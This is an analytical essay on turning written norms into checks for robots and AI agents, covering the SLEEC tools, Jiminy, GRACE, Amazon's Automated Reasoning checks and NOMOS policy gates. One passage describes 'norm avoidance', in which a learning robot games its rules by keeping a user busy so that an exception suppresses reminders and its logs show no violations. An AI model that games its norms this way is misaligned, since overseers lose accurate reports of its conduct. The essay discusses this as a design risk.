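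Suppose that a man falls at 12:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, and the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. No robot could obey both. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in the rule and three in their discussion of it, but the rules conflict either way if the alarm follows soon enough.)

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds such clashes by translating the rules into a formal language for timed processes. A model checker then searches for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey. The toolkit also finds redundant rules, such as a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm when another rule already requires a call within two. Because it compares rules in pairs, it can miss a clash that arises only when three rules apply together.

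A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses the whole set of rules. It can also check whether the rules prevent the behaviour they should and still allow the functions they must. This check revealed a worse fault in the fall rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could never call for help for someone who was unresponsive. Silence counted as a refusal, much as an unanswered letter counted as grounds for an estimate under Robodebt.

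Calinescu and colleagues want developers to resolve such problems with the relevant stakeholders, returning to the elicitation stage if necessary. In the case of the unconscious person, they change the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new way to check this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. In the smoke alarm case, they shorten the ban to one minute.

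The one-minute ban removes the clash, but so would any ban of less than two minutes, so somebody has to decide how long a conscious person's refusal should prevent a call. After the minute is up, the revised rule neither requires nor forbids a call. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the finished robot suggests another solution, in which a smoke alarm takes priority over a refusal. That seems closer to what most people would want, since a fire can endanger the neighbours too, but the revised rule contains no such priority. They do not report which stakeholders chose either solution.

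The last stage checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one example, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification tool found a sequence of events in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, so the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four.

If the developers cannot complete a stage, even after going back to earlier ones, the method requires them to cancel the robot. The stakeholders may be unable to agree, a capability that the rules require may be too expensive or not exist, or the robot may no longer be useful once the developers have removed the capabilities that caused trouble. Calinescu and colleagues count cancellation as a good result. In the terms used for checkers, the whole project fails closed. They give no example of a project that ended this way. A company that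 has already paid for the prototype may be slow to decide to cancel.

### Nine rules on a running robot

After the rules pass every check, a system still has to make the robot follow them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, April 2026) describes one such system. In its scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals, and a smartwatch supplies health data. A separate program, the enforcer, reads the current conditions, evaluates nine SLEEC rules and sends the robot any resulting duties, which override whatever the robot had planned.

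The team tested the enforcer on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it produced the expected duties in all of them. The whole process took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules accounted for an average of 1.68 milliseconds. To test how evaluation time scales, the team generated 110 artificial rulebooks with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for rulebooks about the size of the largest published one the team considered, which has 39 rules for a car.

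Speed is therefore no obstacle. The perfect score says less, because the expected answers came from the same nine rules. It shows that the enforcer executes the rules correctly, including any that are wrong. The mealtime rule is a possible example. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder,

- unless the patient is asleep, in which case it gently wakes them, and alerts a nurse if this has not worked within five minutes,
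- unless the patient is in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs the nurse,
- unless the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts the nurse.

The enforcer uses the translation by Troquard and colleagues, in which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. The robot therefore reminds an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat, and alerts the nurse only if a patient at risk is in REM sleep. The rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use appears to apply the last exception that holds, regardless of the earlier ones, so the robot would alert the nurse in both cases. De Sanctis and colleagues say, about a similar exercise rule, that the robot's ordinary control program should deal with severe physical problems. But a nurse who reads the mealtime rule in English could easily expect an alert about the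 awake patient and not get one.

Several of the nine rules require the robot to escalate to a nurse, but none of them covers what it should do if the nurse does not respond. The team also tried one of the exercise rules in a prototype on a real humanoid robot. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not apply the five-minute limit on waking a patient.

The enforcer also cannot detect a case that the rules don't cover. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rulebook is complete, so they define the robot's state as ethically acceptable if no rule applies. They acknowledge that an incomplete rulebook could leave the robot in an unacceptable state. If a situation arises that nobody anticipated, the enforcer treats it as acceptable and the robot carries on without alerting anyone.

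### Jiminy and the police

Stakeholders cannot foresee every conflict, so other designs combine their norms while the system runs. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Three stakeholders supply norms, namely the family, the manufacturer and the law, and the system turns these and its observations into five arguments:

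- The parents argue that the house should tell them, and that it should then leave the police out of it.
- The law implies that the house should alert the police.
- The manufacturer argues that serving its customers means not reporting them unless the law requires it.
- The child argues that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
- An observation indicates that the smoking is recreational.

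Formal argumentation represents these arguments as a graph, in which an arrow from one argument to another is an attack. The system looks for sets of arguments in which no member attacks another, and every argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by a member. Here the observation defeats the child's argument. Two maximal sets remain, one with the law and the observation, the other with the parents, the manufacturer and the observation. The graph shows that the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments are compatible, but it does not determine whether the robot should call the police.

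To choose between the sets, Jiminy compares the values behind them. In the example, the ranking from highest to lowest is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to consumers and health. The law's side has legality and health, and the parents and manufacturer have everything except legality. Liao and colleagues offer two ways of comparing such collections:

- On the "democratic" principle (nobody votes), one side is at least as good as the other if it can match each of the other's values with one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything on the parents' side and nothing there matches it, so the house calls the police.
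- On the "elitist" principle, one side is at least as good if all its values rank at least as high as some single value on the other side. Both sides include health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and the result is a tie.

So even a complete ranking may leave the conflict unresolved, depending on the principle chosen. The outcome also depends heavily on the ranking itself. If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic principle would favour the parents and the house would not call the police. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image. But when legality ranks highest, the democratic principle makes any side that appeals to legality beat any side that doesn't.

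They take the ranking as given. Their formal framework links every argument to the stakeholders who contributed it. This is better provenance than most of the systems described so far provide, but the framework doesn't record who set the ranking. The house could tell the family that the law's norms led to the call, but not who placed legality above responsibility.

A later version of Jiminy can give one stakeholder precedence over another, depending on the context. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, summarises its three steps. The system first weighs the arguments, then pools the stakeholders' norms to see whether the combination resolves the dilemma, and finally applies rules about which stakeholder prevails. People still have to write these rules, which could, for example, let a doctor prevail in a medical emergency and a resident prevail in the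 choice of curtains.

### What GRACE does with an unranked conflict

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (January 2026), Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues separate moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. Their architecture has three modules. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module picks the most useful action among them, and a guard blocks any action that does not fit a permissible type. A Moral Advisor outside the system observes its behaviour and corrects it. The advisor may be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, a set of professional norms or a mixture of these.

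One example is a hypothetical AI therapist that starts with a reason to protect private data and a higher-ranked reason to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which is private. Only the privacy reason applies, so the system does nothing. Afterwards, the advisor objects that it should have reported the risk. The moral module then adds a reason to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

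The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The reason to report harm now conflicts with the reason to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The moral module classifies both options as permissible and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. It may consider the severity of the risk or the chance of a successful intervention, but also how each option serves its own goal. In the example, the decision-making module chooses to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

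Jahn and colleagues built GRACE to keep moral decisions out of the part that pursues goals, yet that part decides cases the moral module cannot resolve. This seems the wrong place to send them. If a therapy service rewarded long conversations, that part might choose responses that keep the patient talking. The system could ask the advisor before acting, but a person at risk may not have time to wait for an answer. The stakeholders therefore need to choose in advance what the system does while it waits. For a threat of self-harm, it would presumably call for help.

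The advisor's later feedback may not rank the two reasons either, because in the formal design the advisor responds only to a violation. If the system happens to choose well, the advisor gives no feedback, and the decision-making module chooses again next time without a ranking. A single objection, however, can produce a very general ranking. The correction about the park placed every foreseeable harm above every kind of private data, although an advisor who wanted the system to reveal a location might not want it to reveal a medical history.

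Each piece of feedback records the action taken, the type of action the advisor expected and the reason. It does not record who gave it, so a patient's preference and a committee's considered judgement enter the system in the same form. Adding the advisor's name would be easy, and without it nobody can tell whose ranking to review when two advisors disagree.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a prototype on the same principle. A simulated delivery robot crosses a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the water or find someone already drowning. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, supplies reasons the robot lacks and ranks them when they conflict. Dargasz considers a robot that has learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them, and so pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning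 person. She calls its reasoning arguably sound. Many people would disagree, and their complaint would be with whoever supplied the ranking. A rule-based program played the judge in the experiments, so they tested whether the robot can learn from consistent feedback, but not whether a group of people would give consistent feedback. Jahn and colleagues also leave tests with real human advisers to future work.

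### Violations as reasons to change a rule

When a system breaks a norm, the problem is sometimes in the norm, though people usually correct the system. Calinescu and colleagues expect that trying to apply general standards to particular robots will expose gaps and loopholes in the standards, and they think a cancelled project can show regulators where more work is needed.

De Sanctis and colleagues extend this to robots in service. They annotate each clause of their nine rules with the principles it serves and those it violates. For example, if a patient who values privacy agrees to exercise with the door open because the room is too warm, the robot starts the session, and the annotation marks this as a violation of privacy to avoid harm. Waking a patient for a meal is marked as a violation of dignity. These violations are principled in that the people who wrote the rules foresaw and accepted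 them. The enforcer also keeps logs for manual inspection, and problems that appear in operation can prompt the stakeholders to revise the rules.

A centre could use the annotations and logs together to count its compromises. If the robot woke patients before half of all meals, the staff might decide that lunch is too early. The count would need to separate violations that a rule prescribed from the robot's failures to do its duty, since only the first kind is evidence about the rule. It would also need to include the reason for each violation, since a robot opening doors because the heating was broken would be evidence about the heating.

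A robot may log few violations because it is exploiting exceptions to its rules. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", in which a system that learns by trial and error games its norms, somewhat as a taxpayer uses a loophole. ALMI, for example, must tell the user about a meal within ten minutes, or later if the user is occupied. If giving reminders lowered a learning robot's reward, it could keep the user occupied to avoid giving them, and the log would show no violations. The log should therefore record how often each exception applied and whether the robot caused the condition that triggered it.

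### Who chose the stakeholders

One objection to all of these designs is that whoever selects the stakeholders has already decided which values the rules will reflect. The rehabilitation study partly supports this objection. De Sanctis and colleagues drafted the rules and then interviewed four experts, all academics in computer science and related fields who had published on SLEEC methods. They report no interviews with patients or nurses. Two of the experts thought that a consent clause protects autonomy, but the team sided with one who thought that it merely reflects a legal requirement. This decision affected only a label, but a dispute about the robot's behaviour would have gone through the same process, in which all the authors had to agree to a change.

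The study is better documented than most. The team published the interview transcripts and the successive versions of the rules, so a reader can trace a change to the expert who asked for it, although the experts are identified only by number.

In the smart home, the choice of stakeholders matters less than the objection suggests. Without the manufacturer, the parents would still oppose the law, and legality would still win on the democratic principle. Whoever ranks the values has more influence there than whoever chooses the stakeholders. But the teenager has only one argument within the family's set of norms and no norms of their own. A separate stakeholder for the teenager might have questioned why the house monitors a bedroom at all.

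Some faults also have little to do with anyone's values. Probably no group of stakeholders would want the robot to leave an unconscious person on the floor because that person had not assented. The tools can find such faults whoever wrote the rules, but LEGOS-SLEEC can report that the rules block an important function only if somebody has listed that function as important.

When no stakeholders are chosen, the engineers usually decide by themselves, which settles the values even more narrowly. The objection is therefore a reason to record who took part, who ranked the values and who can reopen a decision, and to let people outside the project propose participants, rather than a reason to abandon consultation. Calinescu and colleagues concede that developers still lack good methods for negotiating a shared ranking and for deciding when to stop. This gap matters more because their cancellation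 rule ends the project if the stakeholders cannot agree, which gives a developer who wants to deploy the robot a motive to invite people who are likely to agree.

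## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, with seven verdicts instead of two

The method that Calinescu and colleagues use for robots needs developers and stakeholders to draft every rule. Amazon sells a service in which language models draft the rules from a customer's existing document, and the customer's experts then correct the draft. The service is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on language models from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

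Automated Reasoning checks are mainly used to test a chatbot's answers against a written policy. If an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that she is entitled to a refund, the airline may face a legal claim. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service checks such an answer and measure how often the service is right.

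### Rules drafted by a language model

The service first cuts the policy document into passages. In each passage, a language model looks for statements it can express formally. It declares the variables it needs and writes rules that connect them. Each variable has a description in English and a type, which can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one of a fixed list of values. If the model writes a malformed rule, it gets the error message and tries again. The service then combines the results from all the passages, merging variables with similar meanings and dropping duplicate rules.

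The rules use a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. These are programs that look for values of the variables that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The sign "=>" means "if ... then", so the rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave. The subset has no words for "every" or "some", but it allows rules to multiply variables. This takes it outside the decidable fragments, so the solver may run out of time on such rules.

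Experts can then vet the result, although Amazon makes this optional. A program flags contradictory rules and unused variables. Experts who don't know SMT-LIB can read the rules as English sentences, which are built from fixed templates to avoid errors that another language model might add. The solver can also generate test cases whose results follow from the rules, so the expert only has to judge whether each result is what the company intended. Reading everything can take a long time. When An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

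The service mostly avoids judgement terms by asking companies to leave them out. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* lists "subject to manager approval" and "case-by-case" as wording poorly suited to extraction. For difficult documents, it suggests having a language model first rewrite the text as if-then rules, which somebody should compare with the original. If the rewrite dropped the manager's approval and nobody noticed, the checker would approve answers that promise leave the manager can still refuse. Keeping "the manager has approved" as a true-or-false variable would be safer, because an answer that did not mention approval could not then pass as proved.

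### The seven verdicts

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave and the chatbot says she is eligible. The premises are that isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is 18, and the claim is that eligibleForParentalLeave is true.

The solver compares the translations by meaning, so two models can word the same thing differently and still agree. Each translation's confidence score is the share of models whose translations imply it. The default threshold requires all the models to agree. If two of three models translated the chatbot's answer as "eligible" and the third as "not eligible", the two versions would score 2/3 and 1/3, and neither would reach the threshold.

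In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim. The recommended actions come from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Verdict | Condition | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Too Complex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits | Split the input, or reply that the answer could not be verified |
| Translation Ambiguous | Too few models agree on a translation | Ask the user to clarify |
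| No Translations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables | Serve the answer unchecked, or let another filter handle it |
| Impossible | M implies that P is false | Ask the user to clarify, and if that fails look for a fault in the policy |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false | Rewrite the answer using the rules it broke, and block it if repeated attempts fail |
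| Valid | M and P together imply C | Serve the answer and log the proof |
| Satisfiable | M and P together imply neither C nor its opposite | Rewrite the answer to include the missing condition, or ask the user about it |

The solver has to test for Impossible before the three verdicts below it. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every claim, so without this test, a claim based on them would be both Valid and Invalid.

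Valid, Invalid and Satisfiable correspond to true, false and unknown. The other four verdicts indicate why there is no answer, which a router could use to choose a recipient. Judgement terms have no separate verdict. A judgement term may result in Satisfiable if the policy has a variable for it, and in No Translations if it doesn't.

An answer can also be marked Satisfiable when it makes a promise that the policy does not support. In AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the policy gives parental leave to employees with a year's service, and an answer promising it after three months is Invalid. That verdict is correct only if the formal policy also says that nobody else qualifies, which the parental leave rule printed above does not. With that rule alone, the answer is Satisfiable, because another rule might grant leave after three months. Logic programs have the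 reverse problem, as Kowalski showed, because they add the "only if" by default. In Amazon's system somebody has to add it, and the person vetting the policy may not notice that it is missing. The omission could be serious, because one of the actions AWS suggests for a Satisfiable answer is to serve it with a caveat.

### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission policy. The regular fee is $50, and the low-season fee is 75 per cent of that. Seniors get a 40 per cent discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the resulting fee in credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60, in multiples of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to the final expense.

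A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough money. The answer depends on whether she buys credits. She can use 15 of them, because 20 would exceed half of the $38.125 fee.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
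| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash + $9 for credits = $32.125 |
| With 10 per cent tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The premises are that she is a senior, it is low season and she has $35.40, and the claim is that she cannot enter. The claim is true in the first column and false in the second, so the verdict is Satisfiable. The service returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. When An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer, both called it valid. Both noticed that credits would reduce the discount, but neither worked out the total price with credits.

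The verdict follows from the rules, but it seems too mild. The visitor asked whether she could get in, and she can, so "no" is wrong. The solver treats anything the premises leave open as an unknown value, so it doesn't distinguish something she can choose, such as the number of credits, from a fact about her, such as her age. The policy would need quantifiers, which this subset lacks, to express the claim that no way of paying would work. The recommended rewrite would still help her if it told her to buy 15 credits.

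In the published output, the "final admission fee" is $35.75 with tax in one scenario and $38.125 without tax in the other. Either the example is inconsistent or the policy model lets the variable mean two things. Vetting should catch this kind of mistake, but it is easy to miss when each number looks plausible on its own.

### From a verdict back to the handbook

When the service creates a policy, it also creates a fidelity report, which breaks the source document into numbered statements that each contain one fact. For each rule, the report lists the supporting statements, explains how they support it, and gives an accuracy score between 0 and 1. A coverage score shows how much of the document the policy captures.

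The staff who wrote a handbook can use this report without reading any logic. If a statement has no rule attached, the policy may have missed it. AWS warns that a rule with no supporting statement may have been inferred by the language model. Anyone who later edits a rule has to regenerate the report, or it will describe the old rule.

Each policy has a working draft and numbered versions that nobody can change. A Valid verdict comes with the rules that prove the claim, and an Invalid one with the rules the claim violates. Each rule carries its own identifier and that of the policy version. An auditor can therefore trace a chatbot's answer to a rule, find the version in force that day, and look up the line of the handbook behind it. This is probably the most complete provenance of any system described so far.

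AWS recommends logging the question, the answer, the verdict, each rewrite and what the application did. Its sample log entry has no field for who approved the policy, so a company that wants to know who accepted a doubtful reading has to record that itself.

### 99.4 per cent soundness, 14.9 per cent recall

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, which they built from an existing set of questions about 59 documents. Many of the original answers are correct only under certain conditions. To create bad answers, the team removed conditions, reversed answers or combined contradictory ones. The test has 377 correct answers and 186 others, including 14 for questions that cannot be answered from the documents. The team ran each case three times, using policies that nobody had vetted, which gave 1,689 decisions.

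They counted each verdict as either Valid or not Valid. When all three models had to agree, the checker accepted 169 of the 1,131 good answers and 10 of the 558 bad ones.

Recall is the share of good answers accepted, here 169 ÷ 1,131, or 14.9 per cent. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that were not false acceptances, here 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689, or 99.4 per cent. They acknowledge that this measure rewards a checker for abstaining, and report recall alongside it for that reason. A checker that accepted nothing would score 100 per cent for soundness, and one that accepted everything would still score 67 per cent, because only a third of the answers were bad.

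The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers directly and with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several generated responses. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Soundness | Recall | Bad share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three of three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
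| Amazon's checker, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | – |
| Accept everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 100% | 33.0% |

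Redundant translation reduces false acceptances from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halves the number of good answers accepted. The last column matters most to a customer who gets an approved answer, and there the checker's lead over the judges is small. About one in 18 of its approved answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 for the judge with extended thinking. That gap could be due to chance, especially since the 1,689 decisions cover only 563 distinct cases.

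An and colleagues prefer soundness because their customers, who run chatbots, want to know how often any request will lead to a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which checker to buy. The judge with extended thinking accepted 453 more good answers than Amazon's checker and 39 more bad ones. If a person reviews every answer a checker doesn't accept, Amazon's checker is cheaper than the judge only when a wrong approval costs more than about 12 needless reviews. Above about 17, having people review every answer would be cheaper still. This range is narrow, and its limits are imprecise because they rest on only 10 false acceptances.

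The limits would also change, and Amazon's case would be much stronger, if the chatbot were already reliable. If only 5 per cent of its answers were bad and the checker otherwise behaved as it did in the test, about one approved answer in 160 would be wrong.

A system that barely works can still score highly for soundness. LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, scored 99.9 per cent, but it accepted only 75 good answers and failed to formalise the case at all in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

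AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". Accuracy ordinarily means the share of decisions that are right, and by that measure the checker scored 42.4 per cent in this test, less than if it had accepted everything. The 2025 announcement more specifically claimed up to 99 per cent "at detecting correct responses", but the checker detected 14.9 per cent of the correct responses in this test. The advertised number looks much more like a measure of soundness.

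### Vetting an airline's refund policy

Several hours of vetting improved the results in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test cases, soundness rose from 96.8 to 100 per cent and recall from 25 to 45.5 per cent. With the vetted policy, the checker accepted none of the 18 bad answers, but a checker that wrongly accepts 15 per cent of bad answers would still have about a one in 20 chance of that result. The vetting used about two-thirds of the cases, so the results on those cases may overstate how well the revised policy performs.

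The experts found errors in the rules that the language model had written from the policy. The policy says early on that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model had written both as unconditional rules, so the system returned Impossible for a correct answer about a passenger denied boarding, along with the two conflicting rules. An expert could see that the second rule was an exception to the first.

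Other problems were in the policy itself. It doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim the refund for a delay of at least five hours, or what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel. Somebody who can decide for the airline has to answer these questions, because better translation can't resolve them.

All these results come from Amazon's own team, which included a few university researchers. The altered version of the question set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the main test. An and colleagues concede that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. There appears to be no published independent test of the service.

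### Where the other answers go

The service operates in "detect mode", meaning that it returns a verdict and the customer's application controls what happens next. The application can still serve an answer when the verdict is Invalid.

If a person had reviewed every unaccepted answer in the main test, they would have read 1,510 of the 1,689, and nearly two thirds of those were already correct. At the same rates, a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would send about 8,900 for review, which would take roughly 300 hours of work a day at two minutes each. An and colleagues argue that low recall means "more deferrals, not more failures", but this is true only if the company has people to handle the deferrals.

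They suggest that companies send difficult cases to experts or customer support agents. None of the actions recommended in AWS's two tables sends an individual answer to a member of staff, though. Most return it to the language model for rewriting or ask the user a question. In a guide for start-ups, AWS promises that "your user never sees the rewriting loop" because it takes milliseconds. But An and colleagues report that one validation takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so three rounds could keep a customer waiting for 15 to 45 seconds.

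Rewriting does rescue many answers. On vetted policies from six businesses, the share of Valid answers rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds. The success rate within five rounds depended heavily on the first verdict:

| First verdict | Answers that became Valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No Translations | 40.0% |
| Translation Ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

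An application should not keep rewriting an answer marked Impossible, because the fault may lie in the policy, which the chatbot cannot edit. It should send the case to someone responsible for the policy.

A rewriting loop also gives a bad answer several chances to be accepted. On the ConditionalQA questions, the team allowed up to ten rewrites and then looked at the 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable. Amazon's checker had accepted an answer to one of them. Three language-model judges working together accepted answers to nine, and each of the other methods accepted answers to all 14. The sample is tiny, but it is some evidence that repeated rewriting is less likely to get a bad answer past the checker than past a language-model judge.

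When the permitted rewrites run out, AWS suggests returning the best answer with a warning or a default message. The first option fails open, though the user sees the warning. AWS's sample chatbot also sets a time limit on clarifying questions and resumes processing if the user doesn't reply. A developer who copies it should make sure that the chatbot cannot give an unqualified answer after a question times out.

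### A fake doctor's note

A Valid verdict covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims she can submit homework late because she has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checks might return Valid for her claim.

This is a kind of silent default, but developers can probably detect it if they read more than the verdict. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, and AWS tells developers to treat untranslated text as a warning.

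The sample code that AWS publishes makes this mistake easy. It combines several findings into one result by taking the worst, and it ranks No Translations as less serious than Valid. If one part of an answer is proved and another part is untranslated, the overall result is Valid, and the recommended workflow serves the answer. The workflow also serves the answer if the models can translate none of it. This makes sense when somebody asks a human resources chatbot about the weather, but No Translations also applies to relevant statements for which the policy lacks a variable, and the system lets those through unchecked.

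An application could accept an answer as Valid only if every part of it has been translated, except parts that another filter identifies as irrelevant. This would probably lower recall further.

The check can also fail to run. In two of the three ways of calling the service, developers must mark the text they want checked. If they forget, the request succeeds without an error, and the only sign that nothing was checked is a usage count of zero. The company may then wrongly believe that it has checked thousands of answers.

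Even when the translation is complete, the checker takes the user's statements as given. If an employee says she works full-time, the checker uses that as a premise without looking at her contract. "Valid" therefore means that the answer follows if her statements are true. That is enough for a chatbot giving information, but an employer granting leave based on the verdict would still need to check her record.

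### Translating the rules back into English

Redundant translation compares models with one another, so it cannot catch an error they all share. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) test a different check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. The check translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, a language model tries to identify which of the three translations went wrong, and the program repeats that translation and any later ones.

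The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 44.7 to 67.1 per cent of the rules, depending on the model and the statute. After up to three repairs, they matched for 78.9 to 85.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the source of the error almost every time, which made its repairs resource-intensive. When Claude did the diagnosis for GPT-5.2, matches rose to 90.7 per cent for traffic rules and 94.7 per cent for wildlife rules.

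A match is only limited evidence that the translation is correct, because the solver never compares either formula with the original rule. Suppose the rule is that full-time employees with a year's service may take leave, and the first translation drops "full-time". If the second translation accurately turns that formula into English, and the third accurately turns the English back into a formula, the two formulas match and the rule passes without "full-time". Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that repeated omissions get through.

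Still, a mismatch seems to be a useful warning, perhaps because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. One of the researchers read 25 formalised rules without knowing which had passed, and found small errors in 1 of the 14 that passed and 3 of the 11 that failed, with no serious errors in either group. The sample is too small to show that the difference is real. It also suggests that most mismatches are false alarms, so a company that sent every mismatch to an expert would again have the expert reading mostly correct work.

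Comparing the original rule with the English back-translation would expose the missing "full-time", and a person can do that without knowing any logic. Amrollahi and colleagues made this comparison with a language model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, but only to analyse the results afterwards. The model flagged about 16 per cent of the rules that had passed, though it often misreads legal text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about computer programs, compares the two versions clause by clause in both directions, which should reveal dropped conditions as well as invented ones.

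Amazon's service could use either method when it creates a policy. It now relies on the fidelity report and experts. Neither method would have settled the question about Ryanair's five-hour delay, because a perfectly faithful translation would preserve the ambiguity. Texas statutes also refer to one another, but Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule separately. The conflict over passengers denied boarding came from two rules in different parts of a document, so both rules could have passed if each had been checked on its own.

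## Written policies compiled into gates for AI agents

Amazon's service checks what a chatbot tells a customer. An AI agent can also act for the customer by calling tools, which are functions that look up a booking, change a flight or pay a refund. Companies usually put their policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. A gate is a program between the agent and its tools. It checks each call the agent proposes against the rules, and the tool runs only if the gate allows the call.

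In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a compiler that turns a written policy into such a gate. They tested it mainly on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent must follow an airline's or retailer's policy while serving simulated customers.

### From a sentence to a rule

Each NOMOS rule consists of an identifier, a type, a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on the tool that changes flights, with the condition that the cabin is basic economy. The compiler works in four passes:

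1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. EXTRACT, the only pass that uses a language model, proposes candidate rules. The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list. The program then works out whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. When an earlier version let the model write rules freely, some came out reversed and blocked the permitted case.
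3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects candidates that could not work. EXTRACT runs five times because its output varies, and only rules that a majority of the runs produce survive.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules with their sources, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

People write the list of conditions in advance, along with a small program to evaluate each one, and their choice of conditions determines what the rules can be about. The list for the benchmark's three customer-service domains has 34 conditions.

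### Rules that block themselves

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. EXTRACT turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. RESOLVE checks whether a rule blocks a tool the agent needs to satisfy that rule, and if so, removes the tool from the rule.

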